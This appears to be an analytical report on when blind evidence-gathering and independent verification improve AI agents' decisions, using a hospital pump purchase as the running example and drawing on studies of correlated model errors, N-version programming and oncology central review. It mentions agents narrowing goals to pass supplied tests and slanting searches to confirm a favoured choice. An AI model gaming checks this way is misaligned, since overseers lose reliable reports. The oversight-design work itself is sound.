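*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) had 37 open models solve problems from nine sets and check answers to them, and measured how much a checker improves on the solver alone. If a solver gets 60 of 100 answers right, and the checker accepts 50 of these along with 20 wrong ones, then 71 per cent of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 11 percentage points.

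Models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from a checker in the same family, and most from one in a different family. Part of this pattern may come from strong models checking weaker ones, whose answers contain more errors to remove. But checkers accepted a larger share of wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the solver's, and that share doesn't depend on how many errors there were to find. Models with more training in step-by-step reasoning were worse at rejecting their own errors but better at checking answers from other families.

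Checkers also helped most on logical and mathematical problems where, as with Sudoku, checking a solution is much easier than finding one. Most of the hospital's questions are questions of fact, which are no easier to check than to answer because the checker needs the same knowledge as the solver.

Using two different models can help the checks catch more errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had models review 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Two reviews by fresh Opus sessions together found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7 per cent. But the mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so some of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. A cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was no better than a fresh Opus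 session.

This experiment provides little evidence about the purchasing agent's own mistakes. Someone had planted the errors, so they weren't necessarily ones that Opus tends to make and then overlook. If a model's own errors are the hardest for it to detect, a second model might help more in practice than it did here.

### Different companies, similar mistakes

Switching to another company's model may not change the gatherer's mistakes much. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. On another with 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Errors matched somewhat more often between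 models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

The pattern holds for recent models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better response in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no link and 1 means they always err together. By a standard formula, three such judges provide as much information as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) = 1.4 independent ones.

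They also made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two independent judges were each wrong in 8 per cent of cases, one would repeat 8 per cent of the other's errors. At 7.7 times that rate, it would repeat 62 per cent. That isn't far from the 79 per cent that Jin and colleagues found within a single model, though the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. Some of the shared errors may also come from mistakes in the answer key, which would make every good judge seem wrong.

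The strong models' errors were much less correlated with those of small open models, averaging only 0.07. Errors by judges from different companies were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models. A hospital that wants independent mistakes might therefore do better to choose a very different kind of gatherer than to switch from one leading company to another. But using a weaker model to gain independence means accepting lower accuracy. The small models chose the better response only about two-thirds of the time. A vote among GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was right in 93.3 per cent of cases, compared with 91.5 per cent for a vote among six leading models and five small ones.

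Shared errors limit the accuracy of voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best model alone. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions, but voting couldn't reveal which one. Similarly, if the hospital had several gatherers and only one found the recall, the decider would need to read the recall notice rather than count dossiers, because a count would favour the gatherers who missed it.

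The figure is even higher for forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and puts the usual range for people at 0.1 to 0.3. A surprising outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, so some of this correlation would arise even between models with nothing in common.

### Programmers who worked apart

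Engineers faced the same problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority result. The method relies on the assumption that programs written independently also fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption.

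In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. Each version was run through a million tests, according to the engineering writer Jack Ganssle. The versions were very reliable individually, but two or more failed on the same input far more often than chance would predict. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently at the 99 per cent confidence level, though only for the one program they studied.

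These programmers were different people and effectively blind to one another's work, but that wasn't enough to prevent common failures. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes the common failures to shared readings of an ambiguous specification, similar designs and similar reasoning. The hospital's brief is also a specification, and using different models can't protect against an error in it. If the brief asks for "recalls" and the regulator files some serious problems as "safety notices", two unrelated models may both leave the notices out.

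Some proponents of N-version programming criticised the experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* explains that the experiment tested one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures. That leaves open whether the method is worth using. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Les Hatton later showed that using several versions can still improve reliability in practice when their failures are correlated. Likewise, the gatherer that repeats 16 of the agent's 20 mistakes still contradicts the other 4.

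### What new evidence can add

A same-model gatherer would probably do better on the hospital's purchase than in the medical experiments, where the models were small and both attempts used the same image. A gatherer can search, and a document that the agent never read can correct a mistake that both would otherwise make. When Polat and colleagues checked molecular formulas, for example, using a database removed most of the errors, while neutral questions alone removed few. None of the studies of shared errors above had one model research a decision twice on the open web, so they don't show how often a blind gatherer's searches would lead it to the same mistake as the agent.

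Searching helps only if it finds new information, which doesn't always require a different model. The gatherer could expose the mistake about B if its brief included a search for recalls under earlier company names, or if it had the regulator's full list of recalls.

The hospital can also measure how many mistakes the two systems share by running the agent and the blind gatherer on old purchases whose outcomes it knows. It would count how often the gatherer is wrong when the agent is wrong, and how often when the agent is right. In the example with shared mistakes, these rates are 80 and 5 per cent. With independent mistakes, both are 20 per cent. Asking the gatherer to guess the agent's choice can't replace this test, because a gatherer that can't guess the choice may still be wrong in the same cases.

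Such a test needs many known mistakes. If the gatherer repeats 16 of 20, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from 56 to 94 per cent. A single hospital buys infusion pumps too rarely to collect even 20 mistakes, so it would have to include other equipment or pool its records with other hospitals.

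## What does blinding cost?

Blind research takes more work than informed research because a blind gatherer has to look into options that nobody intends to choose. If the hospital's gatherer knows that the purchasing agent has proposed B, it can look only for facts that could rule B out, such as an open recall on B's pumps. At eight searches per supplier, the informed gatherer makes 8 searches, while a blind gatherer makes 24 to cover all three suppliers. But the shorter search only shows whether B is acceptable, and even an informed gatherer has to research A to find out whether A is better.

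### How much searching a comparison needs

Statisticians study a simplified version of this problem called best-arm identification, which means finding the best of several options by taking noisy samples of each. Suppose the hospital is comparing five pumps. The leader's true quality score is 0.1 higher than the runner-up's and 0.3 higher than the scores of the other three. Each test returns a pump's true score plus a random error.

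If the gatherer averages n tests of a pump, the typical error of the average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. To tell two pumps apart, that error must be a fixed fraction of the gap between them, so n must be proportional to 1/gap². A gap of 0.1 therefore needs 1 / 0.1² = 100 units of testing per pump, and a gap of 0.3 needs 1 / 0.3² ≈ 11.1. The number of tests in a unit depends on how noisy the tests are and how sure the hospital wants to be.

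| Pump | Gap | Equal sampling | Well-directed sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 0.1 (to the runner-up) | 100 | 100 |
| Runner-up | 0.1 | 100 | 100 |
| Three others | 0.3 each | 3 × 100 | 3 × 11.1 |
| Total | | 500 | 233 |

Equal sampling tests all five pumps as thoroughly as the closest comparison requires. Well-directed sampling stops testing the three weaker pumps once they are clearly behind. The leader needs 100 units because the gatherer must measure it as precisely as the runner-up to tell them apart. For this reason, *An Algorithm for Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification with Combinatorial Exploration* (2025) sets the leader's gap equal to the smallest gap.

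*On Finding the Largest Mean Among Many* (2013) calls a sum of this kind the hardness of the problem, H. A method that finds the best option with probability at least 1 − δ needs at least c × H × log(1/δ) samples, where c is a constant. The minimum number of samples therefore grows slowly as the required certainty increases, but quickly as the other options get closer to the best one.

### The agent's head start

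A blind gatherer can manage with 233 units instead of 500, the same as an informed one, by redirecting its effort as its own results come in. It could give all five pumps 11.1 units each (55.6 in total), drop the three that are clearly behind, and give the remaining two another 88.9 units each (177.8 in total), all without knowing which pump the agent proposes.

In practice, a blind gatherer would need somewhat more samples, because it doesn't know the gaps in advance and early results can mislead it. *Towards Instance Optimal Bounds for Best Arm Identification* (2016) handles an unknown H by guessing it, stopping when the sampling outgrows the guess, and restarting with a guess a hundred times larger. An informed gatherer faces the same difficulty. If it has to be as reliable when the agent is wrong as when the agent is right, knowing only that the agent proposes B doesn't reduce the sampling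 it needs.

A blind gatherer can't use the testing the agent has already done. If the agent has already used 55.6 units of testing to rule out the three weaker pumps, a gatherer that accepts those results needs only 178 more, a saving of 24 per cent, but it also accepts any mistakes in them. A blind gatherer also loses the benefit of seeing a correct suggestion, which raised most models' accuracy in Xiao and Yu's experiment.

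The calculation is only a rough guide to research on the web. Documents are not independent tests of equal quality, and one recall notice can settle a question that twenty reviews leave open. A bench test also takes more resources than a search. *Best Arm Identification with Resource Constraints* (2024), which traces the measure to a 2010 paper by Audibert and Bubeck, extends it to samples that use different amounts of a resource. And a gatherer often has a fixed number of searches instead of a required level of certainty. *On the Existence of a Complexity in Fixed Budget Bandit Identification* (2023) proves that with a fixed budget and enough options, no single measure of this kind captures the difficulty exactly.

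Still, based on the calculation, the brief could require a minimum number of searches for each supplier, then let the gatherer spend the rest on the closest rivals.

### A break-even rule

Whether the extra research is worthwhile depends on how often it changes a decision and what each change is worth. Suppose an agent places many orders of similar size, and blind research costs $40 per order. In 2 per cent of cases it reverses a harmful choice, which saves $50,000 each time. In 1 per cent it reverses a good choice, which loses $20,000 each time. The expected gain per order is

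0.02 × $50,000 − 0.01 × $20,000 − $40 = $1,000 − $200 − $40 = $760.

The next table changes one input at a time until the gain disappears.

| Input | Assumed value | Value at which the gain is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful choices reversed | 2% | 0.48% |
| Saving from each | $50,000 | $12,000 |
| Good choices reversed | 1% | 4.8% |
| Loss from each | $20,000 | $96,000 |
| Cost of the research | $40 | $800 |

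The gain depends most on how often harmful choices are reversed and how much each reversal saves. Halving either removes $500 of the gain. The price of the research hardly matters, since doubling it removes only $40 and it could rise twentyfold before the gain disappeared.

The rate is the harder of these two inputs to estimate. A hospital can estimate what a bad purchase costs, but it can learn how often blind research prevents one only by running the research on many orders and finding out which reversals were right. If it finds that blind research reversed 4 harmful choices in 200 orders, the 95 per cent interval for the true rate runs from about 0.5 to 5 per cent, so the expected gain could be anywhere from roughly zero to $2,300.

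A gatherer that shares the agent's errors leads to fewer reversals. In the earlier example of 100 purchases, such a gatherer contradicted only a quarter as many of the agent's choices, good and bad, as an independent one did. If both reversal rates here also fell to a quarter, the gain would be $250 − $50 − $40 = $160.

The $760 is the expected gain from blind research over no research. To find the value of blinding, the hospital has to compare blind research with informed research. Suppose an informed gatherer costs $15 and reverses harmful choices in 1.2 per cent of cases and good ones in 0.3 per cent. Its expected gain is $600 − $60 − $15 = $525, so blinding adds $235. If the informed gatherer caught harmful choices in 1.7 per cent of cases, its gain would be $775 and blinding would lose $15, even though the blind gatherer would still catch more bad purchases.

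Few organisations publish these inputs, but researchers have estimated the cost per changed decision in stroke trials, where a committee rechecks whether patients had a stroke and how disabled they are. *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?* reports an average of about £2,300 per changed decision, and a total above £100,000 in two of nine trials. In the example above, $40 per order and a 3 per cent reversal rate come to $1,333 per changed decision. The stroke review also found that these checks rarely affected a trial's result, though they may matter when blinding is compromised. A low cost per changed decision therefore doesn't justify blinding if the changes don't affect what anyone does.

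### Second readings of cancer scans

Cancer trials have the longest record of paying for a second, blind opinion. Many of them measure progression-free survival, the time until a patient's cancer gets worse or the patient dies. Doctors at the patient's hospital judge from scans whether a tumour has grown, and in an open-label trial they know which drug the patient is taking. In blinded independent central review, specialists elsewhere read the same scans without knowing the treatment.

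*Patient, Physician, and Assessor Blinding in Phase III Randomized Trials in Oncology* found central reviews in 111 of 237 trials. Thirty-nine of those 111 were already double-blind, so the local doctors weren't supposed to know the treatment either. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not recommended central review for blinded trials, according to its response to Amit, Bushnell and colleagues (2009), in *Blinded Independent Central Review of PFS Endpoint*.

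Several groups have since checked how much central review changes trial results. *Meta-Analysis of 49 Roche Oncology Trials* (Lian, Fredrickson and colleagues, 2023) divided the hazard ratio from central review by the one from local doctors. The average was 1.044, so central reviewers found slightly less benefit. It was 1.062 in open-label comparisons and 1.014 in double-blind ones. The two readings agreed on statistical significance in 40 of 46 comparisons. Only the local reading was significant in five, and only the central reading was significant in one. Larger gaps were more common in small trials. The researchers work for Roche and its subsidiary Genentech, which would save money if regulators required fewer reviews, but they included every eligible trial regardless of its result.

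Other collections give similar results:

- Eljilany, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *Survival Assessment by Central Review vs. Local Investigator in Metastatic Melanoma*, found an average difference of 8 per cent across 12 trials. In their example, this changes the estimated time to progression from 14.3 months to 13.2.
- Tang, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Concordance in assessments between investigators and blinded independent central review (BICR)*, found that both readings agreed on statistical significance in all 33 of the blood cancer comparisons they could test. Some of these researchers work at Pfizer.
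- In a double-blind stomach cancer trial, *Value of central review of RECIST v1.1 outcomes* reports that the review changed the date of progression for 5 of 147 patients and the hazard ratio from 0.39 to 0.40.

These gaps are much smaller than the 27 per cent that Hróbjartsson and colleagues found for time-to-event outcomes. One possible reason is that some local readers didn't know which treatment the patient received. Dodd notes in *Use of blinded independent central review of PFS in definitive trials* that nobody knows how often local readers have this information. The cause of the remaining gap is also unclear. Eljilany and colleagues found larger differences in double-blind trials than in open-label ones, whereas a bias from knowing the treatment would produce the opposite.

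Central review can also introduce its own error. Once a local doctor decides that a tumour has grown, the patient usually leaves the study and has no more study scans. If the central reviewer disagrees, there are no later study scans to show when the tumour did grow. The unblinded doctor's decision has then limited the evidence available to the blind reviewer. The same could happen to a blind gatherer if the purchasing agent had already told supplier C to withdraw its quote.

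### Why a comparison protects against leniency

Doctors can be lenient without distorting a trial's result. Tang and colleagues compared local doctors' and central reviewers' assessments of whether patients had responded to treatment. The odds of a response were higher in the local doctors' assessments, by 23 per cent in the experimental groups and 30 per cent in the control groups. Because the leniency was similar in both groups, the estimated treatment effect was practically the same whether it was based on the local or the central assessments.

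A trial without a control group lacks this protection. The evidence on whether investigators in such trials overestimate response rates is mixed. *Local Investigators Significantly Overestimate Overall Response Rates*, a 2022 review of these trials, found that they do. Tang and colleagues found hardly any difference between investigators and blinded reviewers in 29 single-arm trials, and *Assessment of Objective Response Rate by Investigator vs. Blinded Independent Central Review* found none in trials that supported the approval of drugs for solid tumours.

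An informed gatherer that researches only B provides nothing to compare B with. If it dismisses a fifth of all alarm faults as user error, B looks safer than it is, and the dossier has no figures for A and C with the same flaw. Some of the 16 extra searches that a blind gatherer makes therefore provide a fair comparison, which an informed gatherer could also provide if the hospital paid for the same searches.

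### Checking only a sample

Full central review is expensive and seldom changes the result, so Dodd, Korn and colleagues (2011) proposed reviewing only some of the patients in *An audit strategy for progression-free survival*. As Amit and colleagues describe the method, the audit takes place only if the local readings show a large and statistically significant benefit. Central reviewers then read the scans of a subset of patients, and statisticians use the results to estimate the hazard ratio a full review would have produced. In one breast cancer trial with a large effect, auditing 20 per cent of patients would have confirmed the benefit 88 per cent of the time. Moderate effects need larger audits, and even a full review may not confirm a small one.

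A drug industry working group developed a different method, which compares how often local and central readers disagree in each treatment group. It checks whether local doctors declare tumour growth too early in the control group or too late in the treatment group, since both would favour the new drug. *Model free audit methodology for bias evaluation of tumour progression in oncology*, by Stone, Macpherson and colleagues, describes a rule under which central reviewers read everyone's scans only if the sample shows more bias than a threshold set in advance.

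The hospital could use the second method within a single purchase. Suppose an informed gatherer has classified 300 incident reports on A's pumps and 300 on B's, and a blind one rereads 60 from each set. If the informed gatherer excused 12 of B's faults that the blind one counted, but only 3 of A's, it was probably too lenient with B, and the blind gatherer should reread the remaining reports. If the informed gatherer excused 12 for each, the comparison is still roughly fair.

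Such audits can miss a bias. Dodd mentions an FDA comparison of both methods in 26 trials, in which the method based on disagreements repeatedly failed to detect bias in a carcinoid tumour trial. In 2012, the FDA's cancer drug advisers agreed that audits deserved consideration, but opposed abolishing central review and wanted to keep the "threat" of a full review.

Sampling also works less well across purchases than within one. In a trial, every patient contributes to one answer, so a sample can show whether that answer is sound. Each purchase is a separate decision, so a harmful order outside the sample goes through. If researching an order has an expected gain of $760, researching a random 200 of 1,000 orders gains $152,000, compared with $760,000 for researching all of them.

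### Choosing what to check

Researching the riskiest orders works better than researching orders chosen at random. Suppose the hospital can pick out a riskier group of 300 from the 1,000 orders, and this group contains 18 of the 20 harmful choices that blind research would reverse and 3 of the 10 good ones. Researching only this group yields a net gain of $900,000 − $60,000 − $12,000 = $828,000, which is $68,000 more than researching everything. Of that difference, $28,000 is saved research and $40,000 comes from leaving the other 700 orders alone, where research would have reversed 7 good choices and 2 harmful ones.

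*Think Again or Think Longer?* (Dip, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) tested selective checking on a small language model, Qwen3-4B. After the model answered each of 500 mathematics problems, a separate program selected which answers the model should check, and it selected 48 per cent of them. Accuracy was 76.3 per cent, compared with 75.5 when the model checked every answer, a difference that could be due to chance. But the share of problems on which a check turned a right answer into a wrong one fell from 2.2 to 1.0 per cent, and the checking used 26.8 per cent fewer tokens.

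When the model could write up to 8,192 tokens in its first attempt instead of 4,096, it reached 76.0 per cent without any checks and used 28 per cent fewer tokens in total than selective checking. Dip and colleagues therefore recommend adjusting the length of the first attempt before adding checks. This advice may not suit the hospital, because a purchasing agent with more searches might use them to confirm its choice of B.

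Their results also show why the break-even rule needs both reversal rates. On a test of common-sense questions, checking every answer corrected about 1.8 per cent of the answers and spoiled 5.9 per cent. At the prices in the purchasing example, that would lose about $300 per case, not counting the cost of the checks. On a set of school mathematics problems, checking corrected 1.25 per cent of the answers and spoiled the same share, so accuracy didn't change. At the same prices, that would still gain $375 per case, because a harmful choice costs more than a missed good one. The model saw the answers it was checking, so these checks weren't blind and the rates only illustrate the rule.

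The best signal for when to run a check was often simple, such as whether the model had finished its answer within its limit. In the school mathematics set, checks raised accuracy from 15.8 to 52.6 per cent on the 38 unfinished answers, but lowered it from 95.7 to 94.6 per cent on the rest. The hospital could require blind research when the agent runs out of searches or finds few records, as well as for large orders. It shouldn't rely only on the agent's stated confidence, which a slanted search can inflate.

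Making each check smaller also saves work. In Apodex 1.1, a system of cooperating agents, a checker receives one claim, the evidence for it and the relevant requirement (Apodex, 2026). The checker looks for counterexamples, consults a different kind of source, or verifies details such as dates and numbers. Apodex, the developer, argues that solving the whole problem again can add a second chain of errors. The system's lead agent orders further investigations only for claims that are weak, disputed or essential to the conclusion.

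The developer reports that the full team of agents scored 38.5 on APEX-Agents, a test of professional work, compared with 34.4 for the same model working alone. This doesn't show how much the narrow checks contributed, because the team also divided up the research. Narrow checks on claims about B alone would also reveal that B is the favoured option, and asking the same questions about A and C would add back much of the work that the narrow checks were meant to save.

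### Delay, repeated work and private records

The $40 in the break-even rule doesn't include the cost of waiting. If the hospital has to hire pumps for $100 a day until the new ones arrive, a delay of 7.6 days uses up the $760 gain. Cancer trials have this problem too. Lian and colleagues warn that late scans or readings can delay a submission to regulators. The hospital can avoid most of the delay by starting the blind research as soon as it has a purchase request, while the agent is still comparing quotes. But it will then pay for some dossiers it doesn't need, because the agent may propose no purchase.

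When the agent and the gatherer work in parallel, they also duplicate database searches and access fees. A program can reduce this duplication by storing each page the agent retrieves and supplying the stored copy if the gatherer requests the same page. The gatherer mustn't be able to browse the store, since the store may hold mostly pages about B. Some duplication is worth the fees, because a gatherer that reused the agent's search results as well as its pages would also miss whatever those searches had missed.

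Access to records may cost more than the searches. Incident reports can contain details about patients, and suppliers' quotes are often confidential. A second system that reads these records is another place they can leak from, and a blind gatherer that treats the options equally has to open files on A and C that an informed one wouldn't need. If each order carried an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of a breach that costs $2 million, the expected loss would be $200, five times the price of the research.

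The hospital can limit this risk by removing patients' names and giving the gatherer read-only access to the files it needs. Apodex describes similar controls, with separate file permissions for different agents and, in one configuration, private workspaces that other subagents can't open. But removing details can remove evidence. If the hospital also removes the ward and time of each incident, the gatherer may be unable to tell whether twelve alarm faults came from twelve pumps or from one.

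## When is blinding feasible?

A hospital can't use blind research for every decision, even if it is willing to pay for it. Some questions reveal the proposed action however they are worded, and some emergencies leave no time for separate research. Whether blinding can work depends on five conditions.

### The conditions and the reasons for them

Blinding is feasible only if the decider has at least two real options. If only supplier B's pumps meet the hospital's specification, every question about pumps is a question about B, so blinding can't hide which supplier the agent proposes. Adding two pumps that the hospital would never buy wastes searches, and the gatherer may notice that they don't qualify. Doing nothing is a real option, but the gatherer may guess from the request for research that someone wants to act.

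Blinding also requires a way to ask for the relevant facts without naming the plan. A question reveals nothing about the plan if people would ask it equally often whichever option the agent favoured. Suppose an agent reviews 100 company databases and proposes to delete 20. The company asks "Does anything still use this?" for 19 of those 20 and 4 of the other 80. A gatherer that receives this question can infer an 83 per cent probability (19 / 23) that the agent proposes to delete the database. If the company instead asks who owns each of the 100 databases, the probability stays at 20 per cent.

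Blinding is feasible only if the records the gatherer searches don't already contain the plan. A separate account and an empty workspace keep the agent's own files away from the gatherer, but they don't help if the plan is in the main source of evidence. In that case, the more the gatherer reads, the more likely it is to find the plan.

There must be enough time for the extra searches that blind research needs, because a dossier that arrives after the decision can't change it.

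Lastly, someone other than the acting agent has to control the brief, or the questions may reveal the agent's choice. Many agent systems don't meet this condition by default, because the agent briefs its own subagents. A developer can fix this by changing the software, whereas the other four conditions depend mostly on the decision.

### Four decisions

Besides the pump purchase, AI agents might propose deleting a company database that seems to be unused, undoing a software update that seems to have brought down an online shop's payment system, or giving a knee replacement to a patient with arthritis who could have physiotherapy instead.

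| Condition | Pump purchase | Unused database | Live outage | Knee treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two real options | Yes | Yes: delete, archive or keep | Yes: undo the update, restart or wait | Yes |
| Facts can be stated without the plan | Yes | Not if the question is about one database | Mostly | Yes |
| Records don't contain the plan | Yes | Usually | No | Not if the chart records it |
| Enough time | Yes | Yes | No | Usually |
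| Someone else controls the brief | Yes | Possible | Only with a brief written in advance | Possible |
| Verdict | Feasible | Hard | Not feasible | Feasible only for general evidence |

Blinding is feasible for the pump purchase because questions about recalls and alarm faults make equal sense for all three suppliers, the regulator's files contain nothing about the hospital's plans, and the brief-writer can work from the purchase request. It would no longer be feasible if the hospital announced its choice or if two of the suppliers withdrew.

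Blinding is harder for the database, because the most important fact is whether anything still reads it. People seldom ask that about a database they mean to keep, so the question hints at deletion. The company could ask about all 40 of its databases: "List every account and scheduled job that has read each database in the past 13 months, with the date of the last read." This wording doesn't suggest that any of them is unused, and the 13-month period covers jobs that run once a year. If the company keeps good access logs, one query may produce the whole list, so including the other databases adds little work.

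The other databases hide the plan only if they resemble the one the agent wants to delete. Suppose 35 of the 40 are read daily and 5 have not been read for months. A gatherer that suspects a clean-up can pick one of those five at random and be right 20 per cent of the time, compared with 2.5 per cent if all 40 looked alike.

The gatherer may also be too ready to call all five databases unused. This bias wouldn't cancel out the way equal leniency towards every pump supplier does, because the company decides about each database separately and could delete one that people need. To test for the bias, the company can include a quiet database that it knows its accountants open once a year. If the gatherer reports that nobody uses that database, the decider shouldn't trust its findings on the others. Blinding fails if the company has no other quiet databases to include.

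Blinding isn't feasible in the outage because there is too little time. Suppose the outage costs the shop $2,000 a minute, and one in ten such reversals is a mistake that adds $100,000 to the damage. By the break-even rule, research that caught every mistake would save 0.1 × $100,000 = $10,000 on average, enough to cover five minutes of delay. Taking 15 minutes to compile a dossier would cost $30,000. Evidence gatherers would also learn the plan from the incident log, because engineers write down their theories and intended fixes as they work.

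Even a quick check may achieve little in an emergency. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that nurses could still have caught when they double-checked a drug before giving it, but all 29 reached the simulated child. In 14 cases, the nurses went over the incorrect step together and didn't notice the error.

The shop can still get some blind evidence by collecting it before anything breaks. A monitoring program can record error rates and recent changes every minute, and a plan made later can't bias what has already been recorded.

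A gatherer who has to read the patient's chart can't be kept blind to a proposed knee replacement if the chart already contains the line "listed for knee replacement in March". Deleting that line may not be enough, since the chart may also contain blood tests that the hospital orders only before operations, or a letter arguing that physiotherapy would be pointless. The hospital could supply the chart as it stood before the surgeon first saw the patient, but the gatherer would then miss whatever the surgeon found. That earlier chart could also hint at the plan if the family doctor suggested an operation in the referral.

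A blind gatherer can still collect general evidence about the two treatments. Without opening the patient's chart, it can search published studies for how people of her age with similar arthritis fare after surgery or physiotherapy. The decider would then have a report on the treatments from a gatherer blind to the proposed action, and a report on the patient from one who knew it.

### Substitutes for blinding

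When a decision fails one of the conditions, five other measures can do part of the job.

| Measure | What it can correct | What it can't correct | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing in questions about other options | Special treatment of the proposed option | Bias towards every option that looks like a candidate | Database |
| Revealing the plan after a first report | Bias in the first report | Bias in anything written after the reveal | Knee treatment |
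| Full search log | Omitted sources and early stopping | Loaded queries and slanted readings, unless someone repeats the work | Outage, for review afterwards |
| Appointed critic | A one-sided search | Doubts that the critic exaggerates | Database, knee treatment |
| Checks that separate rival claims | Reliance on evidence that fits both claims | Explanations that nobody has thought of | Outage, database |

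In the knee case, the hospital would freeze the report on the published studies before giving the gatherer the chart. If the gatherer stresses a risk in the first report and plays it down in the second, the decider can ask what in the chart justifies the change. This comparison doesn't work for facts that appear only in the chart, because the first report doesn't cover them.

A log of the evidence suits a payments outage because software can keep it without delaying anyone. Nobody will read it while payments are down, but a reviewer can later go through the evidence gathered before the decision, without knowing which fix the agent proposed or whether it worked. The review comes too late to help with that outage, but it can show whether the agent tends to look for evidence that supports a fix it already favors.

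### Appointed critics and real dissenters

A devil's advocate, a critic whose job is to argue against the plan, doesn't need to be blind. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) compared such critics with people who really disagreed. The researchers put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups, all three members initially favoured the same option, while in others one member disagreed with the other two. The researchers also varied whether groups used the devil's advocate technique.

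Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001), who describe research on groups of two to seven people, report that appointing a critic reduced the bias toward searching for supporting information, but real disagreement reduced it more. The researchers identified confidence as an important part of the explanation, presumably because people who meet a real opponent become less sure of themselves and look at both sides.

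The closest AI equivalent of an appointed critic is a model instructed to oppose the plan. Similar instructions helped most of the models in Xiao and Yu's experiment but harmed one. To get closer to real dissent, the company could run the first stage of the decision several times, preferably with different models. If a session chose another option unprompted, the company could use it as the critic. Such a session may not defend its choice as a manager would, so the experiments with people don't show that it would search any harder. If all the models share the agent's mistake, none will dissent.

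### Checks that separate rival claims

A well-chosen check can leave even an informed gatherer little room for bias. Suppose the shop's agent is 80 per cent sure that the update caused the outage, and the only other possible cause is a failure at the bank that processes the payments. The gatherer could check whether the trouble began after the update. Suppose the probability of a yes is 0.9 if the update is to blame and 0.6 if the bank is. A yes would raise the probability that the update is to blame from 80 to only 86 per cent, so the decider would learn little from this check.

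The gatherer could instead check whether servers without the update are failing too. Suppose they would fail with probability 0.05 if the update is to blame and 0.95 if the bank is. If they are failing, the odds that the update is to blame drop to 4 × (0.05 / 0.95) = 0.21 to 1, a probability of 17 per cent. This check might take a minute, and even a gatherer that knew the plan would find the result hard to misread. But that gatherer might still choose the first check because it expects a favourable answer, so it needs a rule for choosing between checks.

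*VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure for choosing such checks. A model attempts a task ten times, and the same model then tests the attempts against the source files. One session, the resolver, looks for claims where the attempts differ and chooses checks that would distinguish between them. Another session, the challenger, considers how a claim shared by all the attempts could be wrong. A third session weighs their findings, selects an attempt and revises it.

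In a simplified example with three attempts, the task is to find a company's 2025 revenue in its final report. Two attempts give 100 million, which comes from a draft, and the third gives 120 million. The resolver finds in the version history that the final report replaced the draft. The challenger finds that the amount is in euros, although all three attempts give it in dollars.

The full procedure raised average scores on five sets of office and programming tasks by 6.2 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 6.4 for Claude Opus 4.8, compared with a single attempt. When the same models checked and revised the attempts with the same files and tools but without the procedure, each gained 3.5 points. Access to evidence therefore accounted for only part of the improvement.

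The procedure helped much less when the attempts agreed. On tasks from banking, law and consulting, the attempt it selected for Opus scored 6.1 points above the average attempt where the ten attempts disagreed, but only 0.6 points above it where they all gave the same answer. Yet 34 per cent of the values that all ten attempts shared were wrong. In about 70 per cent of the shared errors that the challenger missed, it had checked an earlier, correct step instead of the later step that contained the error.

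The checker reads all the answers before it chooses its checks, so it isn't blind, though nobody tells it which answer to prefer. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that the checks make tasks take longer. The shop couldn't wait for ten attempts and a full investigation, but it could use a check that distinguishes between two explanations. It should require a second explanation even if the engineers and models all give the update as the cause.

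Another system, described in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026), hides the agent's work and the agent's account of it from the model session that writes the criteria the work must meet. That session sees the task and some information from before the work began. The agent therefore can't narrow the goal to something easier, such as passing the tests supplied with the task. Other sessions carry out the checks and may see the work.

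On 36 command-line tasks with both successful and failed attempts, *Agent-as-a-Verifier* chose a successful attempt in 30, compared with 24 for a method in which the same model scored the recorded attempts. The two methods differ in many ways, so this doesn't show how much hiding the agent's account contributed. But the database company could use the same arrangement. A session that knows only the company's general rules for deleting data could write the criteria, such as a tested backup and written consent from the owner. An informed gatherer could then check whether this database meets them.

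### Double-checking medicines

Before a hospital nurse gives certain medicines, a second nurse checks the drug and the dose. This check is meant to be independent, but the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), which advises hospitals on preventing drug errors, explains in *Independent Double Checks* that the first nurse can easily undermine that independence. If she holds up a syringe and says, "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?", her colleague already knows what to expect.

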